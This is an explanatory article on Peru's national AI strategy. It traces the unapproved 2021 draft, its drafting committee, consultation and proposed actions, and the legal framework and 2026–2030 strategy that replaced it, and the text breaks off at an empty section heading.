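# Peru's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy

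## Who wrote the 2021 draft and who was consulted

Peru's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is the government's plan for developing artificial intelligence (AI) in the country and using it in public administration. Its Spanish name is Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, or ENIA. The government published a first version in 2021 as a working document for 2021 to 2026 (the 2021 draft) and invited comments on it. A version for 2026 to 2030 (the 2026 strategy) is now in force. The state news agency Andina reported in *Peru* (2026) that a ministerial resolution approving it appeared in the official gazette on 1 May 2026.

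### The offices and the legal instruments

Both versions come from the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (the Secretariat), which is part of the prime minister's office, the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (PCM). The Secretariat sets digital policy for the whole Peruvian state. In the preamble to a decree on AI, PCM (2025) describes the national authority's job as directing, evaluating and supervising the use of AI and the promotion of its development.

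That arrangement may change, because in July 2026 President Keiko Fujimori announced a National Digital Authority meant to speed up official paperwork (the newspaper Correo, *Keiko Fujimori informó la creación de la Autoridad Nacional Digital*, 2026). It is unclear whether the new body will absorb the Secretariat. Four months later, the Secretariat was still operating and had a new cybersecurity strategy to supervise, according to Correo's *PCM aprueba Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad 2026-2030 para proteger activos digitales* (2026).

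An ENIA's legal force depends on the form the government gives it. Congress passes laws. The President issues supreme decrees, which ministers countersign. These decrees can add detail to a law but cannot contradict it. A ministerial resolution needs only the minister in charge (at the PCM, the prime minister) and ranks below both laws and supreme decrees. A working document has no legal rank, and officials circulate it so that people can raise objections.

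Peru's AI rules illustrate this hierarchy of legal instruments. The final provision of Law 31814 of July 2023 (the AI Law) requires the executive to write a regulation. The PCM used a ministerial resolution in 2024 to order publication of a draft, but the rules took effect only through Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM (the AI Regulation). A lower instrument can alter a higher one only where the higher one permits it. For instance, Supreme Decree 076-2026-PCM (PCM, 2026) allows the ministry leading a national policy to change that policy's indicators, services and operational activities by ministerial resolution, but only after a technical report and a technical opinion.

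The order to write an AI strategy also came from a supreme decree. Supreme Decree 029-2021-PCM, published in February 2021, regulates the Digital Government Law. Its thirty-fifth final provision, which the Secretariat later quoted in the PCM slide presentation *Datos abiertos para la investigación*, required the PCM, through the Secretariat, to approve a "National Strategy for Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence" within 180 working days, or by around November 2021. The PCM also had to update the strategy every two years and draw it up with the public sector, universities, the private sector and civil society. The decree required one strategy covering both data and AI, but the Secretariat prepared two, and its slides present a data governance strategy alongside the ENIA.

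### The expert committee

The Secretariat names a twelve-member expert committee in the Spanish text of the 2021 draft, the PCM's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. The committee's stated objective was to develop the strategy. Its coordinator was Wester Zela Moraya, who has a doctorate in AI from the Polytechnic University of Madrid and worked at the Secretariat. The office that would be responsible for the strategy therefore also ran the group that wrote it.

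Half of the committee came from Peruvian universities. Luis Zuloaga Rotta was a dean at the National University of Engineering and César Beltrán Castañón a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru, both in Lima. Paco Valverde Tarazona came from UPC and Carlos Calderón from UTEC, two private universities in the same city. Only Flabio Gutiérrez Segura, of the National University of Piura, and Efraín Mayhua López, of San Pablo Catholic University in Arequipa, came from universities elsewhere in Peru. Gisselle Bejarano Nicho was a doctoral candidate at Binghamton University in the United States.

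Miguel Paredes Sadler and María Elena Maguiña came from business. Paredes Sadler was the chief AI and data officer of the insurer Rimac, and Maguiña was a data scientist at Scotiabank in Canada. Omar Flórez, a machine learning researcher who had worked at Intel and Capital One, is listed without a current employer. Claudia Ávila, of the competition and consumer protection agency Indecopi, was the only public official besides Zela.

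No ministry had a member in the drafting group. The 2021 draft lists the ministries of education and of economy, the tax agency, the Comptroller General and the judiciary as public employers of people with AI skills, but none of them had a seat. Neither did Concytec, the state science council, or the data protection authority. No member came from a trade union, consumer association, indigenous organisation or any other civil society group, although the decree had named civil society as one of the four parties to the work. The members' listed qualifications are all in computing, engineering, statistics or business, a narrow range for a document with a chapter on ethics. This left lawyers, social scientists and people affected by public algorithms to be brought in during later rounds of comment.

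Some of them may have come in that way. The Secretariat also thanks 65 people by name (one of them twice), but does not give their affiliations or say what each contributed.

### Three versions and a public consultation

The Secretariat planned three versions of the strategy in three months. In February 2021, the committee would analyse the situation, settle on a vision, develop guidelines and objectives, and complete version 1.0. In March, the drafters would present the strategy to "colaboradores amigos" ("partner friends" in the English text, PCM's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*), gather their suggestions and revise it into version 2.0. The Secretariat does not explain who these friends were or who chose them. In April, it would consult Peruvian and international society through comment forms and talks on subjects such as ethics and the public sector, and produce version 3.0.

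The public consultation came late. In *Opiniones sobre el Proyecto de Inteligencia Artificial del gobierno*, a message to the Peruvian Computing Society's mailing list, Angel Guillermo Coca Balta (2021) wrote that the PCM had presented the ENIA on 11 May and would take criticism and suggestions through an online form until 31 May. The message is dated 1 June, the day after the deadline. It links to Spanish and English versions of the text but mentions none in Quechua or any other indigenous language.

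The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps a database of national AI policies, has a less detailed record of the consultation. Its entry, *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (Documento de Trabajo)*, gives 1 May 2021 as both the start and the end. A one-day consultation is implausible, and the date probably stands for the month, so Coca Balta's dates are more reliable. The OECD lists four groups of participants (business, academia, civil society and the technical community) and two methods, an online survey and online feedback. Civil society was therefore among those invited by May, at the last and widest stage.

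According to the same entry, participants could help define the problem and formulate the policy's objectives. Under the Secretariat's timetable, the committee was to do both in February. Respondents in May could still ask the drafters to remove or add objectives, but they would have had to persuade them to reopen work finished three months earlier.

It is hard to establish whether anyone succeeded. The Secretariat does not appear to have published the comments, the number of people who sent them, or a list of changes made in response. The remaining evidence is a handful of unexplained differences between texts. The English version has a page on citizen security that the Spanish version lacks. It describes cameras that detect fights or suspicious behaviour on public transport, and software from PredPol, a Californian company, for predicting where crimes will occur. The Secretariat's later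 slides also reword the passage on ethics to cover people's privacy and identity, where the draft has only "data protection". Comments may have prompted these edits, or an official may simply have tidied the text.

### The evidence the drafters gathered

The drafters had their own survey of the public sector. In January 2021 the Secretariat asked public institutions whether they were using AI or data science, and 454 replied, about a fifth of the total. Of those, 7%, or roughly 32, said they used AI. The PCM gives the 7% figure in the Spanish text and repeats it in the later slides.

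The reported share of institutions using AI is uncertain and probably too high. The question covered data science as well as AI, so an office that ran statistical models could answer yes. Institutions with a project to report also had more reason to reply. If none of the four-fifths that did not reply used AI, the share across the whole public sector would be about 1.4%. The true figure may well lie between that and the reported share, which makes the survey an uncertain baseline for measuring progress since 2021.

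The institutions that used AI or data science reported using them to predict criminal acts, recognise faces to record attendance, identify crops from satellite images, supervise gas and electricity supply, assess customs risks, and answer the public through virtual assistants. The drafters do not name these institutions or give the number that reported each use. They also describe four Peruvian applications from the COVID-19 pandemic, including the government's contact app *Perú en tus manos*, but do not report how well any worked.

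The drafters counted AI publications by Peruvian academics in Scopus, a commercial index of scholarly literature, and they describe the growth in two ways. In their summary of the domestic situation, they write that publications have quadrupled in five years, mainly thanks to incentives from Concytec and other public funds. Beside the chart of annual totals, they write that publications have risen by almost 400% in seven years. These statements can both be true. Quadrupling in five years means growth of about 32% a year. An increase of 400% means five times as many publications, which over seven years is about 26% a year. Those rates would fit a slow start followed by faster growth. If by a 400% increase the drafters meant four times as many, as people often do, the seven-year rate drops to about 22%, and the two statements agree only if output was flat for the first two years.

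Of the ten universities with the most AI publications, eight were in Lima and two in Arequipa. Computer science, engineering and medicine made up half of the publications.

The drafters report that 95% of salaries for people with AI skills in the private sector fall between 2,000 and 20,000 soles, with a minimum of 2,000, a first quartile of 4,000, a mean of 6,000, a median of 7,500 and a third quartile of 12,500. These figures are inconsistent. With that minimum and those quartiles, the mean must be at least 6,500, which is the average of 2,000, 4,000, 7,500 and 12,500. Most likely someone swapped the labels, and the median was 6,000 and the mean 7,500. The English text has the same numbers. The drafters give no source or sample size for them and do not say whether the salaries are monthly.

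The diagnosis closes with a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The strengths include scientific and mathematical talent, large business groups already investing in AI, and a government that promotes it. The weaknesses include a lack of top-level education, poor data in both government and private organisations, low pay for academic researchers, and very little use of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) by private firms. The government is also listed as a weakness because it is a beginner in AI. The threats include political instability and foreign employers who draw talent abroad. None of the entries is quantified or ranked, so the table doesn't help in deciding which weakness to tackle first. The drafters also cite the consultancy Oxford Insights, which ranked Peru 98th of 172 countries for government readiness in 2020. In the later slides,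 the PCM adds that Peru ranked 15th of 32 in the region and Uruguay ranked first.

### The draft's legal status

The PCM seems never to have approved the 2021 draft. No known resolution or decree approves it. The Spanish text is labelled on its cover as a working document for citizen participation, and the English text is labelled a "First Draft". The OECD still used both descriptions when it last updated its entry in February 2024, and it also uses them in a newer entry, *National AI Strategy*.

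Officials nevertheless treated the ENIA as part of the government's programme. In *Política Nacional de Transformación Digital*, an October 2022 presentation for the Secretariat, Marushka Chocobar (2022) listed it under the sixth objective of the National Digital Transformation Policy, which concerns the ethical use of new technologies and data. The list also includes strategies for smart cities and the internet of things. It shows that the Secretariat meant to have an AI strategy, but doesn't establish whether it had one.

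The draft gave ministries no duties, so they could ignore its six themes or choose to act on them using their own budgets. The OECD assigns implementation to "several ministries" in its newer entry but names only the PCM and the Secretariat. That entry has no budget information. It lists an evaluation whose results are not public, whereas the older entry lists no evaluation. Outsiders therefore cannot check which entry is right.

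The supreme decree required the PCM to approve a strategy by about November 2021. This is the only commitment from the period that anyone can test, and the available evidence suggests the PCM missed the deadline by more than four years. The decree also requires the Comptroller General's inspectors inside each public body to verify that officials meet its terms and deadlines.

When Congress later took up the AI bill, it said in a press note that the national AI authority (the PCM, acting through the Secretariat) would have to send Congress a yearly report on progress in implementing the Digital Transformation Policy and the ENIA. The only ENIA at that point was the unapproved 2021 draft, which had no approved targets to report against.

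## What the 2021 draft proposed and what came of it

The 2021 draft set out a vision of Peru as a recognised Latin American leader in AI research and development, in the everyday use of AI, and in its ethical use. This leadership was meant to speed up national development and reduce social gaps. The draft does not specify who would recognise Peru as a leader, and it gives no date for the goal other than the 2021–2026 on its cover.

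### The six axes

The Spanish text published by the PCM divides the work into six themes, or axes, with 14 objectives and 75 numbered actions. More than half of the actions fall under the first two axes.

| Axis | Objectives | Actions | Examples of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training and talent | 1.1 Develop AI talent at every level of education; 1.2 lead the region in research, publications and patents; 1.3 attract AI research and development; 1.4 narrow the gap in training for women and minorities | 22 | Compulsory programming in secondary schools; scholarships for doctorates in AI |
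| 2. Economic model | 2.1 Lead the region in AI research and development; 2.2 bring AI into public bodies; 2.3 bring AI into firms in key sectors; 2.4 limit the displacement of workers | 21 | Chatbots in public offices; a unit to monitor the labour market |
| 3. Infrastructure | 3.1 Improve local infrastructure; 3.2 connect it and increase its use | 10 | A national high-performance computing centre; incentives for local data centres |
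| 4. Data | 4.1 Lead the region in open data; 4.2 lead it in data on biodiversity, native languages and minorities | 9 | Rewards or penalties to make organisations publish data; a bank of native languages and sign language |
| 5. Ethics | 5.1 Lead the region in the responsible use of data and algorithms | 8 | A register of the state's algorithms; impact studies for systems that classify people |
| 6. Collaboration | 6.1 Help universities, firms, public bodies and international organisations work together | 5 | Research grants that favour joint projects; a regional AI alliance |

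Objective 2.2, under the economic model, covers the government's own use of AI. The draft proposes online courses for officials, chatbots built on open-source software, and public hackathons on problems such as detecting corruption. A new national AI centre would identify uses of AI that serve the United Nations development goals. The fifth action, promoting open-source tools for public-sector AI projects, largely repeats the one on chatbots. None of the five actions requires a ministry to adopt anything. The Secretariat's own survey could have served as a baseline for a target, but no action calls for raising the share of institutions that use AI or for repeating the survey.

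The draft covers research under two axes. Objective 1.2 relies on conferences, visiting professors and incentives for patents. Objective 2.1 relies on more public money, more AI experts to assess proposals, and a rule that winners of public funding must upload their data and code to the government's open data platform. That rule can conflict with the patent incentives, some of which are for the same publicly funded projects, because a team that publishes an invention before applying for a patent can lose the right to one. The draft does not say which aim takes priority.

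The draft also contains a good deal of industrial policy. The government would steer public bodies, universities and smaller firms towards cloud providers with data centres in Peru, and it could guarantee those providers a minimum monthly demand. Publicly funded projects would have to use computing facilities in the country. The drafters argue that electricity is cheaper in Peru than in some neighbouring countries. They do not estimate what the guarantee would cost or say whether researchers would pay more for computing than they would abroad.

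The draft gives much less space to protecting workers. The two actions under objective 2.4 are to set up the unit to monitor the labour market and to promote retraining for people whom AI will affect. Elsewhere in the draft, the PCM acknowledges that informal employment makes the impact of automation difficult to measure. The proposed unit would face the same difficulty, and the draft gives no method for handling it.

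The most demanding rule is in the ethics axis. Any public body using AI to classify people, whether to grant benefits and opportunities or impose sanctions, would need a study of the system's socioeconomic impact to guarantee fairness. The wording for private companies is weaker and hard to follow, saying that regulators would "evaluate an impact study" on the less biased use of algorithms. The draft also proposes regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms can try out products under lighter rules. It emphasises having few regulations in these sandboxes under the economic model, and calls for responsible use inside them under ethics.

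### Could anyone check the actions?

In their outline of the document, the drafters promise priority and non-priority objectives, each of which the country would achieve within a set period. The PCM's English version has the same outline. In the Spanish version, the list of objectives that follows the outline has no priorities or periods.

The draft is less concrete than some of the foreign plans it cites. One British plan was for 16 new doctoral training centres and 1,000 new PhDs in five years. For Peru, the draft proposes creating master's and doctoral programmes and scholarships, but gives no number for either. It also singles out Colombia and Brazil for their progress in carrying out their strategies, which included setting up bodies to manage them, coordinate the work and channel public funding. The draft proposes two national centres for Peru but gives neither the job of managing the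 ENIA.

None of the 75 actions has a numerical goal, a deadline or a budget, though a few name the body that would carry them out. For example, regulators would handle the private-sector impact study, and Concytec and its research fund, Fondecyt, would change how they assess proposals. Six actions mention the national AI centre and two mention the computing centre, but neither centre existed when the Secretariat published the draft.

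About two-fifths of the actions have "promote", "facilitate" or a similar word as their main verb. Another quarter begin with "create", and these are easier to verify because a new institution or programme usually leaves a public record.

The wording of an action affects how much an outsider can check. For example, one action in the draft is to promote 5G mobile technology by publicising its benefits. A single talk by an official would satisfy it, even if no antennas were added, so nobody could prove that the government had failed.

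Another goal is to increase the number of AI publications, counted by the standards of Renacyt, the national register of researchers. An outsider could at least count these, but one extra paper would be enough to meet the goal. Peruvian output was already growing fast, so the government could probably have met it by doing nothing.

The third action would make public research funds consider whether a proposal involves at least two universities, one from Lima and one from elsewhere. Anyone can check for this criterion in the rules of a funding call, and it is clear who would have to add it. But finding it there would not prove that it was added because of the draft.

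The 2021 draft suggests penalties for public or private organisations that do not publish open data, and tax incentives to attract people with doctorates in AI. Both would need a basis in law, which even an approved strategy could not provide.

The drafters come closest to setting targets when they use international rankings. Five of the 14 objectives are to lead the region in something, and for three of those the PCM points to an index: Stanford University's AI Index for research and development, a regional barometer for open data, and Oxford Insights for responsible use. For the first two, officials were to watch the results and act where necessary to put or keep Peru among the top countries in the region. The drafters do not say what rank would be high enough, and they give Peru's starting position only for Oxford Insights.

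### What became of four proposals

A later measure that resembles one of the draft's actions must have its own legal basis, and the resemblance doesn't show that the draft led to it. Some of the actions were already in progress. The national fibre-optic backbone was an existing project, the open data platform was online, Peru had signed up to the OECD's AI principles, and Peruvian universities were teaching master's degrees in data science. Further progress in any of these areas is therefore weak evidence that officials were following the draft.

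The 2021 draft devotes a chapter to the National Center for Innovation and Artificial Intelligence, a proposed decentralised centre of excellence that would do research alone and with universities, companies and public bodies. It would also train people, publish papers, sponsor academic events and recommend which uses of AI the country should prioritise. Under other actions in the draft, the centre would bring researchers home from abroad and decide in which fields start-ups should receive funding. The chapter does not specify the centre's legal form, location, staff or budget.

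Article 11 of the AI Regulation, which is binding, puts the Secretariat in charge of a national centre. The idea plausibly came from the 2021 draft, which the Secretariat also published. But the draft described a research institution with a presence across the regions, whereas the Secretariat is a policy and supervisory office. Beyond this legal mandate, the centre would need its own researchers, published work and some activity outside Lima for the 2021 proposal to count as carried out.

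The National High-Performance Computing Center would manage the country's supercomputers and make them available to universities, public bodies and industry through a fast fibre network. It would also train people to run supercomputers. A more difficult proposal would put all new supercomputing centres, and those built with public money in recent years, under its authority. Peru's constitution makes universities autonomous, and the draft does not explain why a university with its own supercomputer would give up control of it.

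It is unclear whether the state has set up this centre. A founding decree and a budget would be good evidence that it had, but not that the centre governed any existing computers, which would require agreements with their owners. A powerful new computer at one university would not fulfil the proposal, which was for researchers across the country to share existing machines.

The 2021 draft proposes a register of the AI algorithms public bodies use and the data sources for each use. The rule on impact studies depends on this register, because without a complete list of the systems that classify people, nobody can tell whether each has had its study.

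A catalogue of AI applications followed in 2025. Such a list mainly helps people see which bodies use AI and for what purpose. Someone refused a benefit needs to know more, such as what data the system used about them and what kind of algorithm processed it. The catalogue would match the register proposed in 2021 only if its entries included that information and covered the whole public sector. Incomplete coverage is a concern where reporting is voluntary, as the low response to the 2021 survey showed.

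**Programming in schools.** The most firmly worded of the four proposals would make programming compulsory in every public and private school from the first year of secondary education. The draft also proposes an ethics course for children. The Secretariat could not do this alone, because the Ministry of Education sets the national curriculum.

The curriculum is public, but it is much harder to find out what happens in classrooms. A school may put programming on the timetable without having working computers or a teacher who can program. The PCM proposes AI and programming courses for officials, police, soldiers, academics and civil society, as well as AI laboratories for universities, but no action is specifically about training schoolteachers in programming or equipping schools for it. It is uncertain whether the compulsory classes ever began. If they did, the decision would have been the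 ministry's, and the useful question would be how many pupils now receive them.

### Is Peru a regional leader?

In the most recent world ranking, Peru placed 65th of 70 economies, with 56.3 points out of 100, and was ahead of only Venezuela in Latin America. Chacma (2026) reported the result in November in *Inteligencia artificial en el Perú* and attributes it to gaps in technical talent, investment and the adoption of AI by companies.

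The index that Chacma's article presents as a ranking of AI development is IMD's *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026), which covers more than AI. IMD is a Swiss business school that works in Peru with Centrum PUCP, the business school of the Pontifical Catholic University. The previous edition, which Centrum PUCP's *Ranking Digital 2025* (2026) covers, assessed digital competitiveness in terms of knowledge, technology and readiness for the future. IMD widened the ranking to include AI and changed its name for 2026, according to RYT9's *TMA เปิดผล "WDAIR 2026" เผยไทยอยู่อันดับ 43 จาก 70 เขตเศรษฐกิจ*, a press release from Thailand.

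The change makes comparison with earlier years difficult. IMD's *Peru DCR 2023* (2023), a country profile, ranks Peru 57th in both 2021 and 2022 and 56th of 64 in 2023, when it was fifth of nine countries in the Americas. Worldwide, eight economies ranked below Peru in 2023 and five in 2026. Some of that decline may come from the new AI measures or from economies that joined the list later. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that Peru rose towards the top of the region during the years the draft was meant to cover.

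Azurín (2026), in *Perú solo supera a Venezuela en la región sobre adopción digital*, is slightly more positive, reporting that Peru improved relative to Latin America but stayed near the bottom worldwide. Peru could still rank poorly in the region, since a country can gain on its neighbours without overtaking any of them.

The regional comparison also covers fewer countries than it seems to. Colorado (2026) reported in *Colombia retrocede en el ranking de la adopción de la inteligencia artificial* that Colombia came 62nd overall and fifth in Latin America. If Peru was 65th with only Venezuela behind it, then IMD ranked at most nine Latin American economies. Peru was in the middle of Oxford Insights' much longer regional list in 2020, so its low place in IMD's ranking doesn't mean it is second to last in Latin America as a whole.

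Another ranking from the same month is much more favourable. According to Stakeholders' *Perú en el top 3 de América Latina en desarrollo de habilidades* (2026), Peru came third of 18 Latin American and Caribbean economies for developing AI skills together with human skills. That is hard to reconcile with the shortage of technical talent in Chacma's report, unless the two rankings measure different things. People may be learning quickly in a country that still has few specialists, and their employers may not yet use the skills they are learning. This result suggests that Peru is near the front in one part of the training axis, but the vision also included deploying and adopting AI, where IMD's result is so weak.

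Neither ranking measures how well officials carried out the draft. A country's rank depends on what companies invest and how fast other countries progress, so Peru could have completed all 75 actions and still have fallen. The drafters nevertheless chose regional standing as their measure of success, and the government still uses similar language. In a speech covered by Andina's *Peru seeks to establish itself as one of the region's AI benchmarks*, from September 2026, Ricardo Zapata, the head of the Secretariat, called AI a fundamental part of economic development and competitiveness. Being one of several regional benchmarks is a more modest goal than leading Latin America, but it is just as hard to test without a named index or rank.

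## How the 2026–2030 strategy replaced the draft

The PCM never approved the 2021 draft, so it had nothing to repeal when it adopted a new strategy in 2026. In the meantime, the state had introduced rules on AI, starting with a national policy and the AI Law in 2023. The AI Regulation followed in 2025 and set a new deadline for the ENIA.

### The policy, the law and the regulation

The Digital Transformation Policy is the broadest of these. Supreme Decree 085-2023-PCM approved it, according to the minutes of a cabinet session (Consejo de Ministros, 2026). Chocobar listed the ENIA under the policy's sixth objective in October 2022, before the policy was approved, so the final version may word the link differently. That objective, on ethical use, was narrower than the 2021 draft, since more than half of the draft's actions were about training and the economy.

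Article 4 of the AI Law makes the PCM, acting through the Secretariat, the national authority on AI, so moving this role to President Fujimori's planned National Digital Authority would probably require amending the law. A bill in Congress has already sought to amend the same article to make implementation gradual and collaborative across the country. The PCM's *Opinión sobre el Proyecto de Ley N° 13553/2025-CR* is the government's reply to the congressional science committee about that bill.

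The AI Regulation gave the most support to the ENIA. Article 10 of PCM's *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025) lists the ENIA as one of seven instruments for promoting and using AI, along with others such as the Digital Transformation Policy and a separate National Data Governance Strategy. The regulation also classifies uses of AI as prohibited, high-risk or acceptable.

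The Fourth Final Provision required the Secretariat to draft an ENIA to 2030 and gave the PCM one year to approve it. This provision took effect the day after the regulation was published, while most of the regulation took effect only after 90 working days. The deadline was therefore around 10 September 2026.

The PCM had already missed the deadline set in 2021. The new order does not include the earlier decree's requirement to update the strategy every two years. If that requirement still applies, the PCM will have to revise the 2026 strategy by about May 2028.

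The ministers responsible for education, production and justice countersigned the decree along with the prime minister. This gave it broader backing than the 2021 draft, which was written by a committee that included no ministries. But the decree provides no extra money from the Treasury, so public bodies must pay for what the regulation requires out of their own budgets, including the Secretariat's work on the ENIA.

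Article 8 requires the Secretariat to report to Congress's science committee by the last working day of March each year on its progress with the ENIA in force. There was no approved ENIA in March 2026, so the report due in March 2027 will be the first that can cover one.

### The December 2024 plan

While the AI Regulation was still a draft, the government received a more detailed plan for its own use of AI, the summary report *Estrategia de implementación de IA para el Gobierno Digital del Perú* (December 2024).

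The report's authorship is unclear, but outside advisers probably wrote at least part of it. It uses an old name for the Secretariat, Secretaría de Gobierno Digital, a mistake an official who worked there would be unlikely to make. It also has an English title above the Spanish one and uses South Korean examples in its reviews of governance, services and infrastructure abroad. Peru was working with South Korea and the OECD on detailed AI rules at the time, so the advisers may have been Korean consultants.

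The plan consists of three strategies:

- governance of AI based on trust and cooperation;
- a platform of AI services;
- AI infrastructure that can be expanded, together with specialist training.

The sections on governance and infrastructure are much longer than the one on services. The strategy ends with a schedule and a budget, both of which the 2021 draft lacked.

According to the plan, Peru does fairly well in international indices on policy, data and infrastructure, but it lacks AI research and high-performance computing. Ministries run digital systems that do not connect with one another, and they duplicate each other's spending. Public bodies were only beginning to use AI. The health ministry and the public health insurer, EsSalud, were developing tools to read X-rays and predict kidney disease, and the energy regulator Osinergmin was using AI to forecast consumption. The government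 offered public bodies a catalogue of AI tools, but the plan attributes the slow spread of AI services to a lack of direct support.

The same diagnosis presents the 2021 draft as Peru's national AI strategy, as if the PCM had approved it. The plan concludes that Peru had a basic legal framework for AI but lacked specific plans for implementation and data governance, which is a fair criticism of the 2021 draft.

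It is uncertain whether the Secretariat used this plan when it wrote the 2026 strategy. Both cover governance and training, but so do most national AI strategies. The closest match is between the plan's platform of AI services and the AI Peru Catalogue, a platform created under the 2026 strategy on which the state will share data, models and AI tools. However, the Secretariat could equally have based the AI Peru Catalogue on the catalogue of tools that the government already had in 2024.

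### Drafting and approval

The AI Regulation required the Secretariat to draft the ENIA with the participation of public bodies, companies, civil society and universities. The provision doesn't specify how they should participate, so a few meetings might have been enough. It also doesn't require the Secretariat to publish a draft.

It is unclear whether the public could comment on the 2026 text. The government asked for comments on the draft AI Regulation twice in 2024, the second time from 25 November to 6 December through its online forms service, Facilita Perú. But comments on rules for high-risk systems did not necessarily address Peru's goals for 2030, so these consultations cannot substitute for one on the ENIA.

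The 2021 process left a better public record, with a named committee and a text published for comment. Official news reports on the 2026 strategy do not name its drafters.

The work also continued through changes of prime minister, and the PCM met its deadline. Eduardo Arana countersigned the AI Regulation in September 2025. Ernesto Álvarez took office on 14 October, according to the PCM's handover report for the period up to 24 February 2026, *Informe de rendición de cuentas de titulares por cese en el cargo* (2026). Luis Arroyo was prime minister by the official presentation in May.

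Ministerial Resolution 152-2026-PCM approved the strategy. *Toward a Smart State*, an article from the Inter-American Center of Tax Administrations (CIAT), gives the resolution's date as 29 April 2026. The official gazette published it on 1 May, more than four months before the deadline. Andina reported on 6 May that President José María Balcázar and Arroyo had led a ceremony to present the strategy.

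Balcázar's government then had less than three months to start carrying out the strategy before Fujimori's took over. A new prime minister can amend a ministerial resolution by issuing another, without Congress's approval. Dropping the ENIA would be harder, because the AI Regulation lists it among the state's instruments and requires yearly reports on it.

The strategy applies to every public body, Andina reported when the resolution appeared. Citizens, companies, universities and civil society groups may use it as a reference. Companies do not have to follow it, but they still have duties under the AI Law and the AI Regulation. The change from 2021 is much greater for public bodies, which must now appoint an AI officer and write an AI action plan.

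### Vision, objectives and targets

The official accounts describe the strategy's purpose only in general terms. At the presentation, Arroyo spoke of better healthcare and education, a more efficient state and more opportunities for young people. Zapata, speaking for the Secretariat, described digitalisation as a tool for public service rather than an end in itself. CIAT presents the strategy as a way to move from digital government to "smart government".

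None of these accounts mentions the 2021 aim of becoming a recognised leader in Latin America. The strategy may still include that aim, since a few months later Zapata was calling for Peru to become a regional benchmark. But officials talked mainly about services when they introduced the strategy to the public.

According to CIAT, the strategy has a monitoring and evaluation system with goals and indicators up to 2030, which would be a clear improvement on the 2021 draft. However, neither CIAT nor Andina reports any national indicators, baselines or targets. Andina mentions only the indicators that each public body must include in its own AI action plan.

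CIAT's article also goes too far in describing the system as ensuring accountability. Indicators create accountability only if the PCM publishes the results and explains any shortfall. The article mainly recommends AI assistants that answer officials' questions from approved documents, and it discusses the ENIA as part of the legal setting for them.

The choice of baselines will also matter. If the PCM measured progress from the 7% in the Secretariat's 2021 survey, a more complete survey could show a fall even if more institutions had started using AI.

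### From six axes to four pillars

The 2026 strategy has four pillars, while the 2021 draft had six axes. The table compares each pillar, as Andina briefly describes it, with the nearest axis in the draft.

| Pillar of the 2026 strategy | What it covers | Nearest axis of the 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Talent and capabilities | Digital skills for teachers, public servants and students | Training and talent |
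| Innovation and entrepreneurship | Research projects and solutions to public and social problems | Economic model, with some of the research in training and talent |
| Ethical and regulatory framework | Standards for responsible use, protection of rights, transparency and accountability | Ethics |
| Participation and collaboration | Dialogue and joint work between the state, civil society, companies and international organisations | Collaboration |

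These descriptions are too short to show what the full strategy omits, but they suggest some changes of emphasis. For example, they mention teachers, whose training in programming the 2021 draft had overlooked. The AI Regulation takes a similar approach to the new pillar. Under Article 13, the Secretariat works with the Ministry of Education to promote responsible use of AI within the national curriculum. The article also provides for teacher training but does not make programming compulsory.

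The collaboration pillar also looks broader than the old axis because it gives civil society a part in governing AI. The description doesn't specify whether that means a vote, a committee seat or an invitation to a meeting.

Some of the draft's ideas are now in the AI Regulation, which gives them a stronger legal basis than the ENIA could. The clearest example is the impact study for systems that classify people. Article 30 requires public bodies to analyse the impact of a high-risk system before developing or deploying it, and Article 24 counts deciding who can join a social programme as a high-risk use. The analysis is voluntary for private companies.

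Regulatory sandboxes also appear in Article 17 of the regulation. Under Article 16, Concytec and the universities are to promote funding for AI training and research, and to judge the results partly by the number of publications in indexed journals. That measure has the same weakness as the draft's goal of increasing publications.

The draft's proposals for workers are harder to trace. The regulation treats the use of AI to hire, assess or dismiss people as high-risk, which protects them from bad AI decisions, but it doesn't create the labour-market unit that the draft proposed or a retraining programme for people who lose their jobs to automation. Andina's description of the four pillars mentions neither.

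### Where data and infrastructure went

Data and infrastructure each had an axis in the 2021 draft, but neither has a pillar in the 2026 strategy.

Ministerial Resolution 049-2026-PCM approved a separate National Data Governance Strategy 2026–2030, according to *Del dato abierto a la evidencia, la innovación y la inteligencia artificial*, a set of government workshop slides. The resolution has a lower number than the ENIA's, which indicates that the PCM approved the data strategy first. The AI Regulation had set the same one-year deadline for both strategies.

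The workshop slides argue on practical grounds for dealing with data first. They describe AI as an advanced stage in an organisation's use of data, one that depends on reliable records, clear responsibility for those records and systems that can exchange information. Without these, AI amplifies existing errors.

In one exercise, a regional government must decide which provinces should get money to maintain their health facilities. Officials would first rank the provinces by combining data on the condition of the buildings, the population served and gaps in access. A model that predicts future deterioration or demand might help later. According to the slides, officials should keep to the descriptive analysis and not use AI if they don't have enough data for such a model.

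This advice is sensible, but the ENIA requires every public body to write an AI action plan, even if its data is not ready. A good plan for such a body might focus on fixing its records in the first year and include no AI projects during that time. Judging the plan by the number of AI systems launched would penalize the body for following the government's advice.

The data strategy may not have taken over everything in the old data axis. Neither the slides nor Andina's reports on the ENIA mention the proposals on native languages, biodiversity and minorities, so it is unclear whether they were kept.

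The AI Regulation doesn't provide for a separate infrastructure strategy, but the ENIA probably still covers infrastructure. CIAT lists it among the gaps the strategy addresses, along with governance, capabilities and trust. CIAT doesn't say what the government will build or who will pay for it.

The AI Regulation takes a more modest approach to computing than the 2021 proposal for a national supercomputing centre. Under Article 19, the Secretariat may provide cloud computing for AI projects that tackle public problems, and give public bodies, researchers, teachers and students access to it. The new national AI centre must also offer public bodies services for designing and training AI systems. Renting cloud capacity is quicker than building a computing centre and avoids a large initial outlay, but the bills continue for as long as people use it.

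The supercomputing centre is not among the seven instruments in Article 10. Peru may still need one, since the December 2024 plan found that the country had too little high-performance computing for AI and called for more investment. Article 19 allows the Secretariat to provide cloud computing but does not require it to, and sets no minimum amount, so a researcher could not use the article to demand access.

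## What public bodies must now do, and what stands in the way

Peru's 2026 strategy requires public bodies to organise and plan their use of AI, and the AI Regulation sets conditions for the systems they build or run. These duties are separate, so a ministry could comply with the regulation without doing what the strategy requires.

### Duties under the 2026 strategy

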